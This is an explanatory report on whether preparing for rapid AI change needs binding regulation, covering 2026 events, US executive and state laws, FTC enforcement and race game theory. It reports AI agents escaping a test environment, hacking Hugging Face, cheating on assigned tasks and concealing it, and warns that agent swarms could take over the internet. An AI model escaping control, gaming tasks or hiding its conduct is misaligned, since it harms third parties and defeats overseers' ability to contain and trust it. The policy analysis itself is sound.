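# Does national preparation for rapid AI change require regulation, and which policy steps does it need?

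## What a country would be preparing for, and who is asking it to prepare

National preparation for rapid AI change means acting before the effects of artificial intelligence arrive, so that a country can detect them, respond to them and share the gains. In 2026 economists, politicians, journalists and the heads of the leading AI companies called for it, especially in the United States. They disagree on whether it needs binding regulation. Some would rely on voluntary commitments, which companies have no legal obligation to make and may withdraw. Others want companies to have legal duties, with a public body that can check compliance and impose consequences. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which a handful of well-funded developers build. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lead that group. Their competitors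 include Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### How fast AI advanced in 2026

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Developers can then score it on text it has never seen. They take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, average these logarithms and flip the sign. The result is the model's log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions.

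OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's own scores on this measure. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models score below 0.8. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the uncertainty at each step has fallen from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely tokens to about 2.2.

That change looks small, but its timing matters more than its size. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At this rate, which is seven times as fast, it falls about as much in seven months as it used to in four years. The figures come from one company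 and one test set, drawn from that company's own code. They also do not translate directly into skills. OpenAI links scores below 0.8 with its models' new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, but concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A government tracking these scores would therefore learn that new abilities were coming sooner, but little about which ones.

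METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. According to the blogger thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speed-up to automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. It found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic withheld the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

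The writer Naam reads the year differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. At OpenAI, that length grew far more slowly between June and October than the best-known forecasts had implied. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and Naam finds that the gap between the two is widening. Both findings can be true, because models can improve faster than before while offices and laboratories absorb them slowly. If so, it is harder to predict when a country will feel the economic effects than when the abilities will exist.

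There is a case for preparing even if AI advances more slowly than the fastest forecasts predict. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT who has long doubted predictions of an AI productivity boom, told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) that the acceleration around the turn of the year had surprised him. He still called it unrealistic that AI agents would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. But he thought AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, and expected that alone to be hugely disruptive.

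### The events that moved the debate

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally, because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

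The company made that choice itself, while in discussion with US officials. It decided who would get a head start on defence and later expanded access, so that by 6 October security professionals could apply to use a successor model. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to developers less careful about releasing them. Much of the argument over law is about whether a country should leave the next such decision to whichever developer faces it.

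In July AI systems used such skills on a target that nobody had assigned to them. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in what it had thought was an isolated environment. The agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July. *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (Henrys) reports that Hugging Face had by then already found the attack, and had described it in a blog post the week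 before as the work of an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face therefore needed OpenAI only to tell it whose agents were responsible.

The damage was slight, but the agents' conduct troubled specialists. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents had organised themselves to cheat on their assigned tasks and had concealed it. According to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), later reports from OpenAI and outside researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control on several other occasions and that the July attack was larger than the company had first reported.

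The reactions of two security specialists suggest different policies. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, told Henrys that neither AI laboratories nor government evaluators had the means to contain such agents, monitor them and warn the people affected. Matt Suiche, an engineer at another security company, said his firm's agents already achieved similar results without the latest models. If Suiche is right, rules for a few frontier developers would miss part of the danger, and a country would also need defences that work no matter who runs the agent.

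The argument reached the general public in September. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for a slower advance. He argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults as July's could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed pacing, which means slowing some AI development, above all automated AI research, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Under his plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators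 access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

Rivals agreed within a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators too and put off the company's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay with his own proposal for an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, went beyond voluntary steps and asked for a national law that requires testing of frontier models and gives the government power to block the unsafe ones (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

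On 23 September, Altman and Amodei also urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). On 28 September, Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a further warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world was not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

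Critics asked what the companies stood to gain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, since a testing law could burden smaller competitors more. But the warnings also had a financial cost for the people who gave them. Altman delayed a listing, and AI shares fell. Whether a proposal would work is also a separate question from why its author made it.

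By December the calls had led to one signed document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and six company leaders. The Associated Press reported that month (in a story carried by WPXI) that Congress had several bills on safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting, but no consensus on which ideas could pass. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

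### What preparation means

People who call for preparation often mean something else by it, or several things at once. In particular, they confuse it with four other approaches, each of which would lead a government to take different steps.

Speeding up AI differs from preparing for its effects. A country can subsidise chips, approve data centres and train engineers, and still have no way of noticing that AI has begun to displace its bookkeepers. Faster development may increase the gains a country could share, but it also leaves less time to prepare for the effects. According to WPXI, President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, and resists whatever might hinder it. Someone who holds that position on the pace of AI could still want better labour statistics and a well-staffed testing office.

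Preparation also differs from preventing particular harms. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence, and developers put safeguards on their models to stop users from getting help with biological weapons. These measures target dangers that people have already identified. Preparation has to cover effects that nobody has identified yet, as well as effects that few would want to prevent, such as a fall in the price of legal advice that puts some legal assistants out of work. Prevention and preparation need some of the same institutions. A public laboratory that can assess models for dangerous abilities serves both, because it can find known faults as well as things nobody expected.

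Pacing also differs from preparation, because it gives a country time to prepare, which the country could waste. Amodei writes that slowing AI made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. He now says his own field could use the time to study the faults of current models. Governments would need their own plans for the time. For example, they would need to decide who will count the lost jobs and who will have the authority to act when agents escape again.

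Institutions react after the fact by default. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions after its agents had got out. Representative Greg Casar called for compulsory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents after the break-in became public. Reaction is often good policy, and most safety law began as a reaction to disasters, but it works only if there is time to apply the lesson of one event before the next arrives. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Preparation means holding the slow debate earlier. Legislators argue about the response while there is time, then set the condition that will trigger it, as when a benefit rises automatically once unemployment passes a given level.

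### From coordination to a power to shut models down

Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the news company Axios, published two versions of a national plan in 2026, and the difference between them shows how the debate shifted over the summer. His seven-step plan, which appeared in *The Wall Street Journal* in July, relied on coordination among government, business, schools and families. He called their task a generational challenge, "winning the AI race", a phrase that combines speeding up AI with preparing for it. He wanted a working group drawn from the federal government, the AI companies, business, labour, economics, public health and ethics, whose job would be to look ahead.

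Two months later VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, offered five points. He published them on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, and wrote that they channelled the private views of lawmakers, White House officials and AI laboratories. They were:

- a general alarm, with a special session of Congress, select committees and a gathering of AI executives, bioterrorism specialists, job-training experts and safety researchers to plan for scenarios
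- a governing body with the expertise to understand frontier models and the power to review them and shut them down if they behave dangerously
- a universal standard for data centres, under which their owners would supply a community's energy, make good the damage to water and environment, report on their plans and share the financial benefits with residents
- talks with China towards a framework like the one that has governed nuclear weapons
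- the working group from July, which would map problems and benefits before they arrive, write policies before anyone needs them, keep the public informed and speed up work that spreads the gains

The governing body is an important addition because it would need legal power. Companies can join a working group at the invitation of the president or a senator, and they can leave when they like. But an official needs legal power to order a company to switch off its most valuable product, and the company needs a reason to obey even when it no longer wants to cooperate. VandeHei reports that most major laboratories would accept such a body if it covered all their competitors. That condition also suggests that the body would need a basis in law, because a voluntary scheme cannot cover a competitor that declines to join. This report rests on private conversations, though it is consistent with Heck's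 public request for a power to block models.

Even the July plan was less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei wanted the working group to have "actual authority", but does not specify whether he means over federal agencies or over companies. A president could grant much of the authority over agencies by order, but authority over companies would be harder to grant that way. It is also unclear whether the data-centre standard would be voluntary, because he believes the companies would accept the deal immediately but then urges the government to make them. He does not expect any of this to be easy, since he acknowledges that President Trump opposes regulation.

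### The economists' statement

The appeal with the widest support is also the least specific. On 13 July 2026 four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, released an 88-word statement titled "We Must Act Now". The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They foresee possible large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it to complement people and benefit society.

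Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' announcement, reports more than 200 initial signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days there were nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. They range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and include former officials such as former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Some signatories work for AI companies. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Korinek, one of the four organisers, was working there while on leave from the University of Virginia.

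Axios attributes this breadth to a text that is "tight and vague". Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the statement, made the same complaint, telling Guggenheim that it was too weak because "it doesn't establish any principle that the government should seek". Kurz says companies choose how to design AI systems and should design them to augment workers rather than replace them. Acemoglu, who also signed, wants the same change. A government that adopted this idea would have to influence what companies build, which goes well beyond detecting and responding to AI's effects. The 88-word statement does not commit Cowen or Bernanke to that. A guardrail could be a statute or a company's own policy, and an incentive could be a tax or a prize.

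John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected to the whole effort, writing that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it. Korinek in effect answers this objection in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement, where he says that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, that AI may give them a few years, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cochrane's objection is strongest against steering AI, which requires a view of where AI ought to go. It is much weaker against measuring AI's effect on employment or hiring people who can test a model, because a government can do both without knowing which forecast will come true.

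Thousands of people have therefore endorsed preparation without agreeing on what it would oblige anyone to do. By November even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing principles for legislation alongside his company's voluntary measures, while the White House still favoured self-policing. The disagreement is over whether a country needs binding law to prepare or whether company promises and existing government powers are enough, and, if law is needed, which steps require it.

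## The degrees between a voluntary promise and a legal requirement

Many arrangements lie between a promise that a company can drop tomorrow and a law that can keep its product off the market. "Voluntary" and "binding" describe only the two ends of that scale. Four questions help to place a measure on it:

- Whom does it cover? A promise covers those who make it, while a statute covers everyone who meets its definition.
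- Who checks? It may be the company itself, an auditor that the company pays, or a public body that can demand documents.
- What happens on a breach? The consequences range from bad publicity through lost business to fines and a ban on sale.
- Who can change the terms? A company that can rewrite its obligations can also escape them.

A measure can be strict on one test and lax on another, so some "voluntary" arrangements constrain companies more than some laws do.

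### One audit at eight degrees

An independent firm could examine whether a developer's safety controls work, for example whether they would stop the developer's AI agents from breaking into other companies' systems. The auditors could do much the same work whether the audit was voluntary, required by law, or somewhere in between. The developer's reason for letting them in would differ, as would the consequences of refusing.

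At the lowest degree, an audit is the company's own policy. The developer announces it, picks the auditor, sets the scope and decides what to publish. It can cancel the audit the next year, and its competitors don't have to start one.

In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise together, often in front of a government. For example, the Accord's six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can check whether they meet that deadline.

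In a voluntary government review, officials do the auditing instead of a private firm. They may have classified knowledge of threats that a private firm lacks, but they still need the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government unit, tests advanced models under such agreements.

A government can also make the audit a condition of public contracts, which a developer can ignore if it does not want the government's business. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) gives the example of California's certification scheme, which Governor Gavin Newsom set up by executive order. The scheme applies only to companies that sell AI to the state, but the firm expects such standards to shape what other customers demand.

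A duty to disclose is the lowest degree of legal requirement that applies to developers whether or not they seek government contracts. The developer must tell the public how outsiders assess its controls, but need not have them assessed in any particular way. California and New York have chosen this degree. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the result as a policy commitment in the developer's own words, and contrasts it with an audit requirement. A developer could truthfully report very little outside checking, though doing so might embarrass it.

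Illinois requires audits starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the act and with its own safety plan, but does not certify that a model is safe. A bad report could lead to a fine, but not to the model's removal from the market.

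If the law requires approval before release, the developer may not release the model until a regulator is satisfied, and one condition could be a good audit. In September, Anthropic's head of public policy requested something close to this, a power to block unsafe models. A regulator with only a blocking power must act in time, whereas an approval system makes the developer wait.

Liability after harm means a court can make the developer pay for damage. Nobody orders an audit beforehand, but a victim's lawyer can ask why the developer skipped a check that its competitors carried out. Ropes & Gray observe that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a "standard of care", the level of caution the law expects. Liability does not fit neatly at the top of the scale because it takes effect only after someone has been harmed, even though it can reach companies that have promised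 nothing.

| Degree | Whom it covers | Who checks | What happens on a breach | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | The company, or a firm it picks | Bad publicity | The company |
| Joint pledge | The signatories | The signatories and their auditors | Bad publicity, pressure from the others | The signatories |
| Voluntary government review | Developers that opt in | Public officials | Loss of official goodwill | Government and developers |
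| Condition of public contracts | Companies that sell to the government | The purchasing agency | Loss of the contract | The government as buyer |
| Duty to disclose | Developers within the legal definition | Regulator, press and public | Fine | Legislature |
| Duty to be audited | Developers within the legal definition | Independent auditor, then regulator | Fine | Legislature |
| Approval before release | Developers within the legal definition | Regulator | No lawful release | Legislature, or a regulator it empowers |
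| Liability after harm | Anyone legally responsible for the harm | Court | Damages | Courts and legislature |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 is hard to place between a voluntary promise and a legal requirement. Section 3 directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that the developers and the government choose together to receive the models ahead of the public. An earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days (Cooper, Cease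 and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026).

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release, so on paper the order creates a voluntary government review.

Lawyers who advise developers nevertheless told them to expect pressure to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early cybersecurity help and becoming trusted partners. The disadvantage in winning contracts would bring the order close to a condition of public contracts. Cooper and colleagues add that developers that decline could face criticism if their models later harm national security. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the order stops short of mandatory approval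 but appears intended to produce a similar result.

Much stronger pressure came within ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the Fable measure as a ban on use by foreigners, and the public lost all access to the model. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that the company objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". In July the administration approved a broad launch.

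The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes an involuntary system of advance approval. Nobody has shown what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, so the claim that it gave in to a threat is an inference. The inference is plausible because the government had just shown what it could do to OpenAI's closest rival. Section 3(c) does not prevent such threats, since it limits only what section 3 itself authorises. An administration can therefore run a voluntary scheme and still be able to coerce companies with powers it has under other laws, such as export controls.

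The details were to come in a framework that officials had 60 days to design, which made it due on 1 August. They finished it, but the White House decided against publication, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories could not even read it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed, and who described the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

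- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" clearly.
- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and disclaims any restriction on them after their release.
- During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it and detailed logs of who does.
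- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. That makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to correct a serious fault. The exclusion of open models is a larger gap, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This exclusion matters less while the best closed models are well ahead of the open ones.

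The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A company near the threshold therefore cannot tell from any public document whether the framework covers it. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government, and a president can rewrite an executive order without consulting Congress. The Center for American Progress, in an analysis also written by Conner, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through the model of a competitor he had invested in. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Such a law would limit the government as well as the companies, giving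 companies protection they lack while the scheme remains voluntary and secret.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer law can give a voluntary promise some legal force without any new AI statute. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It built much of its privacy enforcement by holding companies to privacy policies they had chosen to publish.

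The same reasoning could apply to claims about audits. A developer makes a false statement of fact if it tells subscribers that independent auditors check its controls every year but has hired none. If customers rely on that statement, for example by giving the company's agents access to their computers, the FTC has a plausible case.

Other broken promises would be harder to punish. A company that openly withdraws its policy before changing its conduct has not misled anyone who signs up later. A promise to the president may not count as a claim to consumers unless the company repeats it in its marketing. Vague wording also protects a company. According to the White House's December statement on the Accord, which CNA reported, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, so a company that tried and failed would not have broken its promise.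 Consumer law thus gives companies a reason to make fewer promises or word them more vaguely.

The FTC has begun to apply section 5 to AI companies. Its proposed policy statement would treat the hidden distortion of AI outputs for ideological ends as possible deception, because it may conflict with explicit or implicit claims about what the product does. The statement concerns bias, so the FTC would have to extend its reasoning to cover safety promises. A separate investigation may test how far the FTC can go. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is examining several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and it expects him to compel documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson opposes new rules that large companies could use to keep out competitors, but wants strict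 enforcement of existing law. He is a vice chair of a White House task force that is studying whether existing liability law can also apply to AI companies.

Even a successful case might have modest results. The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order governing the company's future conduct, and seeks fines if the company violates it. Enforcement also depends on the priorities of whoever runs the agency.

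### State laws that hold companies to their own plans

Three states have gone further and made the safety plan itself a legal duty: California in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

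These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

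Latham & Watkins compare the three laws. As of December 2026, only California's is in force.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
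| Public report on each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
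| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws meet three of the four tests for a binding rule. They cover every developer that meets the definition, public bodies receive the reports, and a breach can bring a fine. They fall short on the fourth because the developer writes its own plan and can change it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects that the plan must address, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. But the developer chooses the level of each threshold. It may also weaken a plan it finds too strict if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

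This is still a real change from a voluntary policy, because a company can no longer ignore its plan while leaving it on its website. Illinois also penalizes a company for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the plan, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Unlike the FTC, the state would not need to show that the statement mattered to consumers.

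The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the leading developers earn far more than that. Bad publicity may well hurt a violator more than the penalty. Only the attorney general can sue under the Illinois act, though victims keep their rights under other laws.

The definitions are narrow too. Under the Illinois text, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. July's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so that clause would not have required OpenAI to report it. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this clause did not apply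 to the break-in. California's lawmakers also narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Outside audits had a similar history. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* recounts that early proposals in California included them, but the final law does not. New York's version of December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul considered its obligations too broad and not specific enough, and signed it only after the legislature agreed to changes. The amended act follows California's more closely and does not require audits. But it gives the state's Department of Financial Services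 broad power to make rules, so officials can add detail without a new statute, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

Illinois restored the audit, and a week after the governor signed the act, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised all three laws and listed independent audits among the elements other states should copy. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) argues that matching state laws can create a national standard in practice until Congress passes one. He would leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have the resources and access to classified systems.

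The audit requirement may still be hard to carry out. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the developers.

Congress could also pass a law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Even without preemption, Illinois allows a developer to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, if the federal document requires independent audits and incident reporting and the state's emergency management agency finds it substantially equivalent. The June order requires neither audits nor incident reporting, and the Accord includes audits but no duty to report incidents.

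## The argument that competition defeats voluntary restraint

The main argument for binding law does not depend on executives lying. A company can mean its promise of caution and still find that competition punishes it for keeping the promise. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, told the Los Angeles Times' *Trump is undermining his own ‘action plan’ for AI, experts say* (2025) that intense competition can create "dangerous incentives to cut corners on safety". The full argument has five premises:

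1. Caution costs a company ground to its rivals, because testing takes time and occupies staff and computers that could be improving the next model.
2. Much of the harm from carelessness falls on outsiders, so a company has little reason to count it.
3. Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping its promise.
4. Some developers never promise anything.
5. A company can withdraw its promise once the promise begins to cost it something.

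If all five are true, voluntary restraint lasts only while it is cheap, and only a legal duty on every developer will hold.

### Two companies and their payoffs

Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model and must choose between testing it fully and cutting corners. The table gives their profits in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B is cautious | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
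| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B is cautious, A earns 6 by being cautious too and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by being cautious and 4 by cutting corners too. A therefore does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 4 each when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

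The table leaves out the effects on everyone outside the two companies. Suppose each careless company also does an average of 5 units of harm to outsiders. Two careless companies then earn 8 between them and do 10 units of harm, a net loss of 2 for the country. Two cautious companies would produce a gain of 12.

Now suppose that a company that cuts corners while its rival is cautious earns 5 units instead of 8, because some customers prefer the safer product and courts compare the company's conduct with its rival's.

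| | B is cautious | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

This is an assurance game. Each company prefers caution if the other is cautious (6 against 5) and carelessness if the other is careless (4 against 1). If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is at least as good for A as carelessness when 6p + 1(1 − p) is at least 5p + 4(1 − p), or when p is at least 75 percent. A trusted agreement is enough, since neither company gains by breaking it. The companies need good evidence about each other, which an auditor could supply without the power to punish.

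The 3 units disappear when both companies are careless, because customers then have no safer product to choose and a victim's lawyer has no careful competitor to point to. Reputation therefore works best in an industry where companies are already careful.

A penalty can also end the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a regulator catches a careless company with probability q and fines it F, so cutting corners costs qF on average. Once qF exceeds 2, cutting corners against a cautious rival earns less than the 6 from mutual caution, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. Once qF exceeds 3, caution is better whatever the rival does.

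| Chance of detection | Fine needed for an assurance game | Fine needed to make caution best in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 2 | more than 3 |
| 50% | more than 4 | more than 6 |
| 10% | more than 20 | more than 30 |

If one unit stood for $100 million, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be 0.01 units, far too little to change the outcome even if the state caught every violation. A power to block release could do much more. If a company caught cutting corners earned nothing, cutting corners against a cautious rival would earn 8(1 − q) units on average, where q is the chance of detection. That is less than 6 once q exceeds 25 percent.

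Law and voluntary agreements can also work together. A penalty too small to force caution on its own may still be enough to make it worthwhile to keep a voluntary agreement.

### What published models of AI races assume

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, any number of competitors each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster. More safety slows development, so each competitor has a reason to reduce its safety in order to win, which gives the others a reason to reduce theirs.

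*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that competitors in the model are also more likely to skimp on safety when they know too much about each other's progress. An auditor should therefore tell rivals whether a developer's controls work, but not how good its next AI model is.

Other researchers divide the race into rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost c, while unsafe ones avoid it and work s times as fast. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives a developer's payoff for one round, in which two developers share a benefit b in proportion to their speed:

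| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

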